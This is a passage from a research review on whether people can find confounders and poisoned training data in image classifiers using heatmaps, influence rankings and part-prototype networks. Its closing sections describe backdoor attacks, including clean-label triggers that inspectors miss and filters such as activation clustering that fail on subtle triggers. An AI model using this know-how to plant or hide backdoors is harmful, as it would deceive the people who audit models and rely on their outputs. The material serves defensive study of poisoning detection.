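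For heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues calculated these values with the structural similarity index. On the bone-age task, the known-signal values were 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blur. Even an informed auditor would have had trouble finding the blur on such a map.

Heatmaps from sound models also tended to highlight the tag, although those models did not use it. The heatmaps' similarity to the ideal "tag only" map was between 0.46 and 0.61. An informed auditor who saw the tag highlighted could therefore have rejected a sound model.

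The cause-for-concern values for the tag were 0.35 to 0.39 for three heatmap methods and 0.75 for a fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods gave no clear warning when the signal was absent from the image. But by their rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so for three of the methods the maps from the two models did differ. A better argument for their conclusion is that an auditor normally has only one model and cannot compare its maps with another's.

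Influence rankings needed a different measure, so Adebayo and colleagues used class agreement, the share of top-ranked training images whose label matches the true class of the inspected image. Other researchers had proposed it as a check on whether a ranking makes sense, but Adebayo's team warns that it can create false confidence in a confounded model.

Suppose the test image is a tagged radiograph of a pre-puberty hand. A sound model that compares bones might rank some hands from neighboring age groups near the top, so perhaps seven of the first ten training images are labeled "pre-puberty". A model that relies on the tag will favor tagged images, which all have that label, so agreement may reach ten out of ten. An auditor who trusts class agreement would then prefer the confounded model. Class agreement did rise in the confounded models.

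The rankings nevertheless contained evidence of the confounder, since for all three signals, the share of top-ranked training images with the signal was higher for the confounded model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the auditor must start from an image that contains the suspected signal and then notice it again in the training images, which favors people who already know what to look for.

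For inspected images without the signal, a statistical test found no difference in class agreement between the sound and the confounded models. But class agreement is based only on labels, not on what the retrieved images look like. If every pre-puberty training image has a tag, any ranking that retrieves those images will show tags, even when the inspected image has none. An experiment with people would be needed to learn whether they notice the tags.

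The rankings themselves are also somewhat uncertain. Influence is difficult to compute for deep networks, so the researchers trained simpler linear models to imitate the networks and ranked training images by their influence on the linear models. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs, so the match was close but not exact.

### Deployment ratings from 200 participants

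Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to the informed or the blinded group and asked for a deployment rating from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), with a reason.

Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, influence rankings, results from a method called TCAV, or predictions alone. TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that somebody has defined by collecting example images, such as "hospital tag" or "floppy ears". The median ratings were:

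| Display | Blinded, sound model | Blinded, confounded model | Informed, sound model | Informed, confounded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Blinded participants who saw the influence ranking gave both the confounded model and the sound model a 3. The control group gave the confounded model a 4, so the ranking seems to have helped if only that model's rating is considered. But a display that lowers the ratings of both models makes people more cautious without helping them tell the two apart. If refusing to recommend a model counts as flagging it, such a display raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

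Blinded participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the confounded model 3, one point lower than the sound one. That is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues did not count it as a rejection. Only informed participants with TCAV rated it lower, with a median of 2. TCAV has an advantage when participants are informed because they can use it to test a suspicion directly, once someone has supplied the concept. A warning alone was not enough, since informed participants who saw only predictions rated the confounded model above the sound one.

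Medians also don't show how many people found the confounder. If five of ten participants spot it and answer 1, while the other five miss it and answer 5, the median is 3. The median is also 3 if all ten are unsure and choose the middle answer, though possibly none of them found the confounder.

The study's significance tests, which compared each display with the control group, show the same problem. Blinded participants gave the sound model a median of 4 both with SmoothGrad and without any explanation, yet the researchers mark the SmoothGrad result as significantly different. Informed participants gave the confounded model a median of 3 with the influence ranking and 4 without it, but this larger gap was not significant.

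Willingness to deploy a model is an uncertain sign that someone missed its bias. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports pilot studies in which people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some participants who rated a confounded dog classifier 4 may have noticed the signal and thought it harmless.

Later work seems to have extended the methods without repeating the blinded experiment on new participants. For *DEXTER* (2025), a system that writes reports about image classifiers, 100 crowdworkers rated how well its reports reflected the presence or absence of gender bias. They judged written reports instead of searching training images, and they knew from the question which fault was at issue.

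### Plain images as a baseline

Sixt and colleagues asked people directly which features a model used, instead of asking about deployment. Their images show two kinds of abstract animal built from blocks. "Peeky" has one pair of legs moved inward and "Stretchy" has it moved outward. Where the legs were ambiguous, the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. They also used cubic blocks for Peekies and round blocks for Stretchies in images where the legs were clear.

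The trained network relied mainly on the legs. Changing their position reversed 41.7% of its predictions, whereas changing the color reversed 7.1% and the shape 3.9%. Changing the background reversed 2.6%, but in no consistent direction.

As a baseline, participants saw a grid of 50 images in five columns, ordered from those the network confidently classified as Peeky to those it confidently classified as Stretchy. The grid shows both classes together, which a list of top-ranked training examples may not do. It is not strictly an exemplar explanation, because nothing links the images to one prediction.

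Other participants saw counterfactuals, which are versions of an image altered until the prediction changes, or automatically discovered concepts, each illustrated by five images with highlighted regions. The researchers recruited 240 people online and kept 192 after excluding poor responses. Each person marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. Three were relevant, so the answers give hit rates for those and false-alarm rates for the other two:

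| Attribute | Plain images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (hit rate) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Color (hit rate) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (hit rate) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (false-alarm rate) | 4.2% | 21.0% | 81.4% |
| Posture (false-alarm rate) | 29.6% | 29.0% | 67.8% |

Across all five attributes, counterfactuals were not significantly better than plain images. They helped people find the color bias, but they also led more people to blame the background, probably because the altered images contained slight background changes. People shown the concept display did worse than guessing. That result matters for exemplar explanations because they look much like the concept display, which shows rows of examples with highlighted patches.

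The written answers help explain why so many people missed the color bias with plain images. Some participants expected every image to fit the pattern. One argued that color could not matter because both animals came in both colors. Most who reasoned this way failed to find the bias, while others did better by asking whether one color was more common. An auditor who rules out a suspected confounder after seeing one exception will miss any that is not perfectly correlated with the label.

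An earlier pilot with the same kind of images, *Two4Two* (2021), had similar results. Of 30 participants, 43% found a color bias and 47% a rotation bias. In both studies the researchers asked about specific attributes. A blinded auditor would have to think of color unprompted, so hit rates would probably be lower in an open search.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) studied such an open search, but using a model's errors on test photographs instead of training data. They showed 15 computer-science students groups of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then checked each description against new photographs and counted it as correct if the detector's accuracy there was at least 20 percentage points below average.

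When the groups were made of errors chosen at random, 35% of the descriptions were correct. With two tools that grouped similar errors, 49% and 73% were correct, and only the second was significantly better than random grouping. Descriptions that fit at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the average for both tools. Three people described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the tools' groups.

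A feature shared by most of the images in a ranked list is therefore only a possible confounder. An auditor can test it as the spurious score does, by adding or removing the feature and checking whether the prediction changes. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes methods that automatically cluster a model's heatmaps to isolate unusual images, but a person still has to decide whether each outlying cluster reflects a fault.

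### Marking the suspect part of a training example

One way to help the auditor form the right hypothesis is to mark which part of a retrieved training example made it influential. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, developed this idea for text. They first compute the influence of a training text $x_i$ on a prediction, then take the gradient of that influence with respect to the words of the training text:

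$$\nabla_{x_i} I(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) .$$

A large value marks a word whose alteration would change the influence most.

The researchers tried several versions on film reviews, which a model classified as positive or negative. Some reviews contain a rating such as "8/10", and the model used it as a shortcut instead of the prose. For 100 test reviews with ratings, they checked whether a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the top five words. One did for 78% of the reviews with the better of two ordinary heatmap methods, and for 48% to 99% with the combined methods, depending on the version. When they ranked training reviews by influence and gave every word in them equal weight, no number reached the top five.

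Influence alone can still expose a pattern in an example's overall form. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that, in a model that answers yes-or-no questions, questions like "Is X the same as Y?" brought up training questions with the same wording. To test this pattern, they changed the questions to "Is X different from Y?", which should have reversed every answer. Only 23% changed, which suggests that the model relied more on phrasing than on meaning.

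The researchers also ran a user study with nine graduate students. They planted adjectives, first names or pronouns that correlated with the sentiment label in the training reviews, then showed each student ten misclassified reviews per task. The students could type in their own text to see how the model responded.

| Display | Correctly identified artifacts | Average number of model queries |
|---|---|---|
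| Influence ranking | 3.7% | 6.4 |
| Heatmap of the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 |
| Combined method | 47.0% | 28.6 |

Most students gave up early with the influence ranking. Long reviews contain many words, and a plain ranking doesn't show which of them mattered. Nine people are too few for a firm comparison between methods. They also knew what to look for, since the researchers had told them to find words that correlated with sentiment.

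Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, applied the same approach to images. In place of the influence function, they used the cosine of the angle between two gradients,

$$S(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_i, \theta),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)\big) ,$$

which is high when a training step on image $i$ would also lower the loss on the test image. The gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heatmap on the training image. In an automatic check, a training step on the top 20% of pixels lowered the test loss on average, while a step on a random 20% raised it.

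They then trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training images of sheep. The network often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, an ordinary heatmap highlighted the sheep, which did not explain the error. The most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the new heatmaps marked the squares.

This case qualifies the condition Adebayo and colleagues set in 2022, because the inspected image did not contain the confounder. But the square was a feature of the sheep class in the training data, so nearest neighbors, or even a few random training images of sheep, might have shown it too. The demonstration also had no participants, so it did not test whether a blinded auditor would have recognized the square as the cause.

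The method also has to start from a mistake that exposes the confounder. Bacha and George had one because their test images lacked the square. A hospital that tests a model on its own tagged radiographs may see no such mistake, so the auditor needs images from elsewhere or with the tag removed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call building such a test set the biggest challenge for these methods.

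## Finding a confounder from part-prototypes

An influence ranking leaves the auditor to work out which part of a training image matters. In a part-prototype network every prototype already corresponds to a patch, so an auditor can look through the prototypes for suspicious ones without waiting for a wrong prediction. Bontempelli and colleagues built a debugging tool called ProtoPDebug on this idea. Their argument for it has four premises:

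1. A confounder can affect the output only if a prototype responds to it.
2. The patches that activate the prototype make the confounder visible.
3. A person who sees those patches can recognize that they are irrelevant to the task.
4. One such judgment covers every image that contains the confounder.

In their example, every training photograph of a crested auklet has a blue square, so the network learns a prototype that responds to the square. It then fails to recognize auklets without a square and mistakes a Laysan albatross with one for an auklet. An auditor who sees that an auklet prototype is a plain blue patch should be able to reject it at once, for all images.

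In this architecture, a class score is a weighted sum of prototype similarities, so a confounder such as the blue square can change the score only by changing those similarities. But rejecting one prototype may not be enough, because in one of the team's tests both prototypes for a species had learned the square.

### How ProtoPDebug works

For each prototype, the software retrieves the training images that activate it most (five in the bird experiments) and highlights the area it responds to. If the highlighted area looks confounded, the auditor marks it. The software then cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation, runs the cut-out through the network and stores the resulting vector in a set $F_y$ of forbidden concepts for class $y$. The auditor can forbid a concept for one class or all classes, since snow, for instance, may be a fair cue for "winter" but not for "wolf". The auditor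 can also mark good patches, which the software stores in a second set, $V_y$.

The network then trains further, with two terms added to its usual loss:

$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\max_{p \in P_y,\; f \in F_y} a(p, f), \qquad \ell_{\text{remember}} = -\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y}\;\min_{p \in P_y,\; u \in V_y} a(p, u) .$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ holds the prototypes of class $y$, and $a$ is the logarithmic similarity that ProtoPNet uses for classification, measured between a prototype and a stored vector. The team sets the constant $\epsilon$ in that formula to $10^{-8}$, so a prototype that coincides with the blue square's vector has a similarity of about 18.4 to it, compared with 0.7 at a squared distance of 1. Lowering the forgetting loss therefore pushes the prototype away from the square. Because of the maximum, the loss counts only the prototype in each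 class that is most similar to a stored vector, so if two prototypes have learned the square, the loss applies to the second once the first has moved away. The remembering loss pulls prototypes toward the patches that the auditor approved. After this training, the auditor inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until none looks confounded.

Bontempelli and colleagues found two problems with the easier fix of deleting the bad prototype. If every prototype of a class has learned the square, deleting them leaves none to identify that class with. And if a network can identify auklets perfectly from the square, training does little to make it learn anything else about them. When the team added a loss term that forced a class's two prototypes apart, one still learned the square and the other learned a patch that was useless for classification.

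### One correction for many images

Bontempelli and colleagues tested whether one judgment can cover many images, using five species from CUB, a standard collection of photographs of 200 kinds of birds. They pasted colored squares onto the training photographs of three species, with a different color for each, and left the test photographs clean. Given a single example of each square, ProtoPDebug matched a network trained without the squares. A rival method, IAIA-BL, learns from masks that mark the relevant pixels of individual images. It did not match that network even with a mask for every training image.

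This is good evidence for cases where the confounder looks the same everywhere. The experiment did not test detection, because the researchers supplied the three examples before training. ProtoPDebug also sometimes learned to rely on water, which was not among the forbidden concepts.

The researchers switched off projection, the step that replaces each prototype with a real training patch, in all their experiments. They had noticed that it drew prototypes closer to confounders, which would have put the uncorrected networks at a disadvantage. Without projection, no image showed a prototype exactly, so anyone inspecting one had to judge it by the training images that activated it most.

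### The experiment with laypeople

For the 2023 version of their paper, Bontempelli and colleagues added an online experiment with natural backgrounds as the confounders. They picked 20 species for which the background made the most difference to the network, then debugged the five most affected. With two prototypes for each species, there were ten prototypes to check in each round. (A later study by Donnelly and colleagues covered 1,509.)

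The researchers recruited laypeople through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and used a new group of ten in each of three rounds. Participants saw photographs with highlighted patches and said whether each patch covered some part of the bird or almost nothing but background. If at least 80% of the group chose "background", the software treated the patch as a confounder.

| Round | Patches shown | Background | Bird | No 80% majority |
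|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97 | 19 | 73 | 5 |
| Second | 74 | 6 | 63 | 5 |
| Third | 78 | 3 | 73 | 2 |

Participants took an average of six seconds per image and agreed with one another 96% of the time. Agreement that high suggests the task was easy, even though participants had an incentive to give the obvious answer. The researchers paid a bonus to people whose answers matched the majority's on five randomly chosen images.

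Agreement isn't accuracy, though, and the researchers published no hit rate or false-alarm rate. They could have calculated both, since they had outlines of the birds and used them to evaluate the network. The 80% rule also makes the group more cautious than its members. If each person independently recognized a background patch 80% of the time, at least eight out of ten would do so with a probability of only

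$$\sum_{m=8}^{10} \binom{10}{m}\, 0.8^{m}\, 0.2^{10-m} \approx 0.68 .$$

False alarms would almost disappear under the same rule. A single auditor working alone would have neither the protection nor the loss.

The feedback improved the network. In the first round, prototypes for three of the five species represented branches or sky. Most of these did not return after the first correction, but a prototype for another species then represented the sea and needed a further correction. The average $F_1$ score, which combines precision and hit rate, rose from 0.56 to 0.69 for the five species. Two species gained 0.26 each, and another gained only 0.01. According to the published averages, the share of prototype activation that fell on the bird rose from 0.68 to 0.90, although the published values for the individual prototypes before correction average 0.72. These results come from one sequence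 of three rounds, on species chosen because the background affected their results so strongly.

The experiment had no control group that looked for the same confounders with heatmaps, nearest neighbors or plain training images, so it can't show that prototypes help people more than other displays do. The researchers also didn't retrain a network on feedback from the bird outlines, so the experiment doesn't show whether human judgments were better or worse than automatic ones.

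A more basic limitation is that participants only had to say whether a patch showed bird or background. The researchers had already decided that background was irrelevant to identifying the species. If one research station put metal bands on its birds' legs, a patch showing a band would count as "bird", even though the band could be a confounder. A birdwatcher might also argue that the sea is legitimate evidence for a seabird. The experiment shows that laypeople can separate birds from backgrounds and that a network can use their answers, but it doesn't test whether a blinded auditor would recognize a confounder.

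Bontempelli and colleagues also tried ProtoPDebug on a network trained to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. They inspected the prototypes themselves and flagged only obvious confounders, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body. After three corrections, the $F_1$ score on radiographs from other sources rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Without the remembering loss in the last round, it would have been 0.40.

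The improvement is smaller than it sounds. About a third of the test scans were positive. If the score is the average of the two classes' $F_1$ values, labeling every scan positive would score 0.26 and guessing at random about 0.49. The corrections may therefore have improved a nearly useless network without making it good. Bontempelli and colleagues suggest that a medical expert could give more detailed feedback about the lungs.

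### Background patches among 2,000 prototypes

Deletion may work better when the confounders are weaker and the network has more prototypes. In *But that's not why*, Gerstenberger, Wiegand and colleagues (2022) compared deletion with retraining on all 200 CUB species, using a network with 2,000 prototypes. Their retraining method resembles ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss. It stores each rejected prototype as an "antitype" that repels the other prototypes, and repeats this for several rounds.

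Software audited the prototypes, with no people involved. It used the outlines of the birds to reject every prototype whose patch didn't touch the bird at all. Before any correction, that was 157 to 251 of the 2,000 prototypes, depending on the run, or about 10% on average.

| | Accuracy after training the last layer |
|---|---|
| No correction | 77.8% |
| Deletion | 77.6% |
| Repeated retraining | 74.9% |

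Deletion barely lowered accuracy, presumably because most species kept several good prototypes. Retraining lowered it by about three percentage points but changed more of the network, and the number of prototypes with at least 75% of their patch on the bird rose from 1,077 to 1,583. The accuracy figures may understate the benefit of both methods. A background that appears with a species in the training photographs probably appears with it in the test photographs too, so a network that stops using the background loses a cue that still works on the test. Bontempelli and colleagues avoided this problem with their colored squares by leaving the squares out of the test images.

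As in the lay experiment, the network learned other confounders after one was rejected. After the first round of retraining, 38 to 77 prototypes were still entirely outside the bird, and none of them showed the same patch as before. It took five rounds to bring the number down to about zero.

Gerstenberger and colleagues put the total effort at about 350 clicks, far less than drawing outlines on some 6,000 training images. But this counts only rejections, and a person would also have to look at the prototypes that aren't rejected. Checking 2,000 prototypes in each of five rounds would take almost 17 hours at the six seconds per image that Bontempelli's participants needed. The simulated auditor also never makes a mistake. With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a person would correctly reject about 165 background prototypes in the first round and wrongly reject about 179 that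 touch the bird.

The borderline cases would be even harder. Roughly 700 of the original prototypes had patches that touched the bird but had less than 75% of their area on it. The software accepted all of these prototypes, although one whose patch shows a wingtip and a lot of sky could be responding to either.

### Text, casts and a wrong label in medical images

A prototype is hard to judge if its patches don't show one recognizable thing. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) observed that in earlier networks the same prototype could stand for different things in the real world. Their design, PIP-Net, first learns prototypes from images without using the labels. It then learns which prototypes count as evidence for each class and gives most of them no weight.

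In the same year, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, applied the design to photographs of skin lesions and to X-rays of bones. The final networks used between 29 and 119 prototypes, few enough for one person to look through. By inspecting them, the researchers found several faults:

- In a hospital's hip X-rays, one prototype responded to text in the upper-right corner of a few images.
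- In ankle X-rays from the same hospital, a prototype that counted as evidence for a fracture responded to casts and splints. Those images came from follow-up visits and should not have been in the collection.
- In MURA, a public collection of bone X-rays, a prototype for metal hardware responded to an image labeled "normal". Metal counts as an abnormality in that collection, so the label was wrong.

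These faults were already in the data, whereas the blue square was planted, so they are more persuasive in one respect. The casts are a particularly good example because a network could score well on X-rays from the same hospital by recognizing the treatment instead of the fracture. The wrong label was found because the prototype gave evidence for one class while the recorded label was the other, which differs from how methods based on neighbors or influence reveal wrong labels.

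The text in the hip X-rays belonged to a prototype from the first stage of training, before the network had learned to use labels. Such a prototype can reveal an oddity in the data even if the final classifier doesn't use it. This helps with cleaning a dataset, but it doesn't show that the text influenced any diagnosis. There are also more prototypes to check at this stage, since the network starts with 768 candidates and later discards most of them.

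Nauta and Hegeman's team did the inspection themselves. A trauma surgeon advised on whether the prototypes matched medical knowledge, but the study had no independent auditors or control group. It reports examples of what the researchers found but not how many faults they missed, so it gives no hit rate. Not every prototype was easy to interpret. A few images of soft tissue also activated the one for casts and splints, so deleting every X-ray that activated it would remove some good ones.

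The researchers propose that clinicians could correct the network by switching off undesired prototypes. For this they chose a skin-cancer collection with a known confounder. Colored calibration patches appear in half of the photographs of benign lesions and in none of the photographs of malignant ones. Because this confounder is known, anyone who tests a correction on the collection already knows what to reject.

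Later results suggest that the approach does not automatically carry over to other medical images. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, tested PIP-Net on 668 images with 14 possible labels. The network produced meaningful predictions for only two of the labels, so an auditor could learn little about the other twelve from its prototypes.

### Splitting a prototype that mixes two features

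If a prototype responds to both a bird's wing and the sky, a user can't remove the sky, which is the confounder, without also losing the wing. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to split such a prototype, based on PIP-Net. Three of ProtoPDebug's creators were on the team. The user sorts the prototype's patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "Something Else". The software copies the prototype, then trains the original to respond to one concept and the copy to respond to the other.

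In a user study, 54 people recruited through Prolific worked with photographs of birds, cars or pets, 18 for each. They saw ten prototypes that the software had selected as the most mixed and said whether each was inconsistent. If they judged a prototype inconsistent, they sorted its patches and then rated the result of the split.

| Photographs | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Rated more consistent after the split | Agreement between participants on sorting |
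|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7% | 88.3% | 89% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% | 87% |
| Pets | 70.6% | 80.4% | 50% |

In this study, unlike the bird-or-background task, people had to detect a fault in a prototype. But the researchers describe no consistent prototypes among the ten, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate. Someone who called every prototype inconsistent would have got a perfect score. The ratings after the split have a similar weakness, because participants judged the results of their own sorting without unsplit or randomly split prototypes for comparison.

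The researchers had body-part annotations for the birds, which provide more objective evidence. Splitting raised the share of patches showing their prototype's most common body part from 84% to 90%, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The low agreement on pets may mean that those prototypes mixed more than two features, which the method can't separate in one step.

Participants didn't have to look for a confounder. A head and a wing are both proper evidence for a bird species, so a prototype that mixes them is confusing but not wrong. Splitting such a prototype could make a hidden patch of sky easier to spot, but the study didn't test this. Even a perfectly consistent prototype may show only a confounder, such as blue squares.

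### Prototypes with named concepts

A misleading prototype is easier to recognize when it is labeled with what it is supposed to represent. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) adds prototypes to concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts such as "blond hair" and then classify the image from those concepts alone. The software cuts an image into parts and matches each part to a prototype. A table shows each prototype's picture beside its concepts, so an auditor can check whether they match.

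The design also ties what the auditor sees more closely to what the network uses. When the network processes one part, the software blacks out the rest of the image, so nothing outside the part can affect the match. The software computes each prototype's vector from the prototype's own picture, so the vector can't contain information missing from the picture. An ordinary part-prototype lacks these guarantees and may match a patch for reasons a viewer wouldn't guess.

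To test corrections, the researchers used colored handwritten digits. In the training data, they relabeled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. As a result, some prototypes had the wrong concept beside their picture. Removing those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labeled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%. Correcting their concepts instead raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

This shows that correcting the table improves the network when the errors are known. Colamonaco and colleagues also ask whether people can find the errors, but they answer with example rows in which the concepts are easy to recognize. They tested no participants and made no comparison with another display. Handwritten digits are also an easy case, since almost anyone can tell a 4 from an 8.

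The planted faults were wrong labels, and the table could be harder to interpret if the fault were a confounder. If a prototype's picture shows a black crown next to a blue square, the concept "black crown" is correct, but the network may be responding to the square. Good segmentation would reduce this risk by separating the bird from its surroundings. But Colamonaco and colleagues didn't segment the CUB bird photographs and treated each one as a single part, so a prototype can include the background.

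## Finding poisoned training data

Confounders usually enter a dataset by accident, but an attacker plants poisoned data on purpose and can choose alterations that are hard to notice. In one common attack, the poisoned data trains the model to output a particular class whenever a certain feature, called a trigger, appears in an image. Researchers call this behavior a backdoor or trojan. The model works normally on images without the trigger, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

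### What an auditor could see

Suppose the trigger is a yellow sticker and the attacker's chosen class is "red-bellied woodpecker". Some poisoned training images might show a sparrow with a sticker and the label "red-bellied woodpecker". An auditor who knows birds can see that the label is wrong without noticing the sticker. If the network relies on the sticker, a nearest-neighbor search or influence ranking that starts from one stickered photograph should then bring up others, many of them with wrong labels.

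An attacker might instead put the stickers only on real woodpeckers and leave every label correct. The auditor then can't detect the attack from a single image. As with an accidental confounder, they have to notice that stickers recur in only one class, and they may have no stickered image to start a search from. Browsing is slow if few images are poisoned. If 1% of the woodpecker photographs have a sticker, a random sample of ten has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

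The hardest case is a photograph that looks normal and has the right label, like the ones Koh and Liang altered too slightly to see. An influence ranking may put such images at the top, but an auditor can't find the fault by looking at them, because nothing visible distinguishes them from clean ones.

Neighbors might still provide an indirect clue. If the network represents an altered woodpecker like a sparrow, the woodpecker's nearest neighbors will be sparrows, and an auditor can see the mismatch. However, an unaltered photograph that is hard for the network to classify can have the same kind of neighbors, so the mismatch is only a reason to investigate.

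### People inspecting poisoned data

The largest of these inspection tests used no explanations. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, recruited 48 experts from three data-labeling companies and gave each of them 1,000 small labeled photographs, 10% of them poisoned. Three experts inspected each of the 16 versions of the dataset, one for each type of attack. They had to say whether each image was clean and matched its label.

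The experts wrongly flagged 9.13% of the sound images. If that rate was the same for every kind of attack, a typical expert's results would be:

| Poisoned images | Caught, out of 100 | Sound images flagged, out of 900 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label only | 92 | 82 | 53% |
| Altered image and wrong label | 89 | 82 | 52% |
| Altered image, right label | Under 14 | 82 | Under 15% |

The first two hit rates are nearly equal, which suggests that the experts mostly noticed the labels and that seeing a trigger added little. When the labels were correct, they flagged poisoned images only slightly more often than sound ones. The last row combines five attacks, some with more noticeable alterations than others, so it doesn't show how often people catch a plainly visible trigger on a correctly labeled image.

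If only one image in 1,000 were poisoned, about 1% of the images flagged by an expert with the rates in the second row would be poisoned. Removing every flagged image would still help clean the data, and in the experts' datasets it would cut the share of poisoned images from 10% to about 1.3%. But Zeng and colleagues found that some automatic defenses that rely on a set of images assumed to be clean become much less effective even when 1% or less of that set is poisoned.

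Researchers who design attacks have run smaller tests, in which participants also saw no explanations. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people who had learned what triggers typically look like did no better than chance at picking the one poisoned image out of five. In a pilot for *SteganoBackdoor* (2025), two of six doctoral students found the one poisoned text among 100, but the researchers considered the test too small to support any conclusion. In *SABER* (2024), three graduate students caught 85.71% and 100% of the poisoned code examples from two older attacks, but only 3.17% of those from a new one.

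Hit rates like these depend heavily on the attack, and the researchers had an interest in showing that people would miss their own. No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much poison people found when shown retrieved training examples, either images or text.

### Filters that use neighbors and clusters

Software can search the same representations without showing anyone a picture. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) introduced an early filter that resembles the five-neighbor rule for wrong labels, but removes an example whenever its label is not the most common one among its $k$ nearest neighbors. The filter can catch an altered but correctly labeled image of a woodpecker that the network places among the sparrows. The researchers report that, with a suitable $k$, it found virtually all the poisoned images from two attacks and removed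 few unpoisoned ones.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) is based on the idea that a network may classify a real woodpecker and a sparrow with a sticker as "woodpecker" for different reasons, and that its last hidden layer may reflect the difference. The method takes that layer's representations of all the examples in a class, compresses them to fewer dimensions and divides them into two clusters, one of which may contain the poisoned examples.

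The clustering step always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the software also needs a way to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. One measure is the silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the representations may not separate well if the trigger is subtle. In the experiments for *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), silhouette scores did not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that included images with triggers. Those triggers exploited weaknesses left by ordinary training, so the result applies only indirectly to weaknesses that an attacker planted.

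Self-influence, the ranking that Koh and Liang used to find flipped spam labels, also did poorly in one of Zeng and colleagues' tests. They labeled 1,000 photographs of cats as dogs, then used several methods to choose the 100 images in the "dog" class that seemed most likely to be clean. A random selection would have included about 17 cats, but the one based on self-influence included 28. The mislabeled cats probably supported one another's labels, like the mislabeled cars in the bus detector's training data.

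No single method has replaced these early filters. Zeng and colleagues' own software divides the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the rest, on the theory that poisoned data differ systematically from clean data. It is meant to find a small clean subset for other defenses to use, but it stopped working reliably when half of the images were poisoned. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) describes a way to trace a suspicious prediction to poisoned examples by training models on many random subsets of the data. *SAGE* (2026) uses similarity again, starting from verified examples.

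Other work examines the trained model instead of its data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) covers methods that analyze a model's weights or reconstruct its trigger. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a 2025 contest to reconstruct triggers for forecasting models. These methods can help an auditor who has a model without its training data, but they don't identify which training examples to remove.

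### Recognizing a planted trigger

A reconstructed trigger is useful to an auditor only if the auditor can tell what it depicts. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 12 triggers planted in one image classifier. Four were small patches, such as a smiley emoji. Four were styles that changed the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were everyday objects, such as forks, which the poisoned training led the classifier to associate with cicadas.

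The researchers compared nine methods, two of them new, of visualizing what pushes the classifier toward the attacker's chosen class. For each trigger, participants saw ten images from one method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A different group of 100 people saw each method's images, and a tenth group saw the images from all nine.

Eight of the methods synthesize images. The ninth, SNAFUE, retrieves natural ones. It starts from a synthesized patch, searches a collection of natural image patches for those with the most similar representations, and keeps the ones that affect the classifier most. This makes it the closest of the nine to a nearest-neighbor display, although it does not retrieve the poisoned training images. The table gives the average share of correct answers for SNAFUE, the three best synthesis methods and the combined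 display:

| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved natural patches (SNAFUE) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Patches from an adjusted image generator (earlier method) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches from a retrained image generator (new method) | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| Synthesized images that strongly activate the target class | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
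| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

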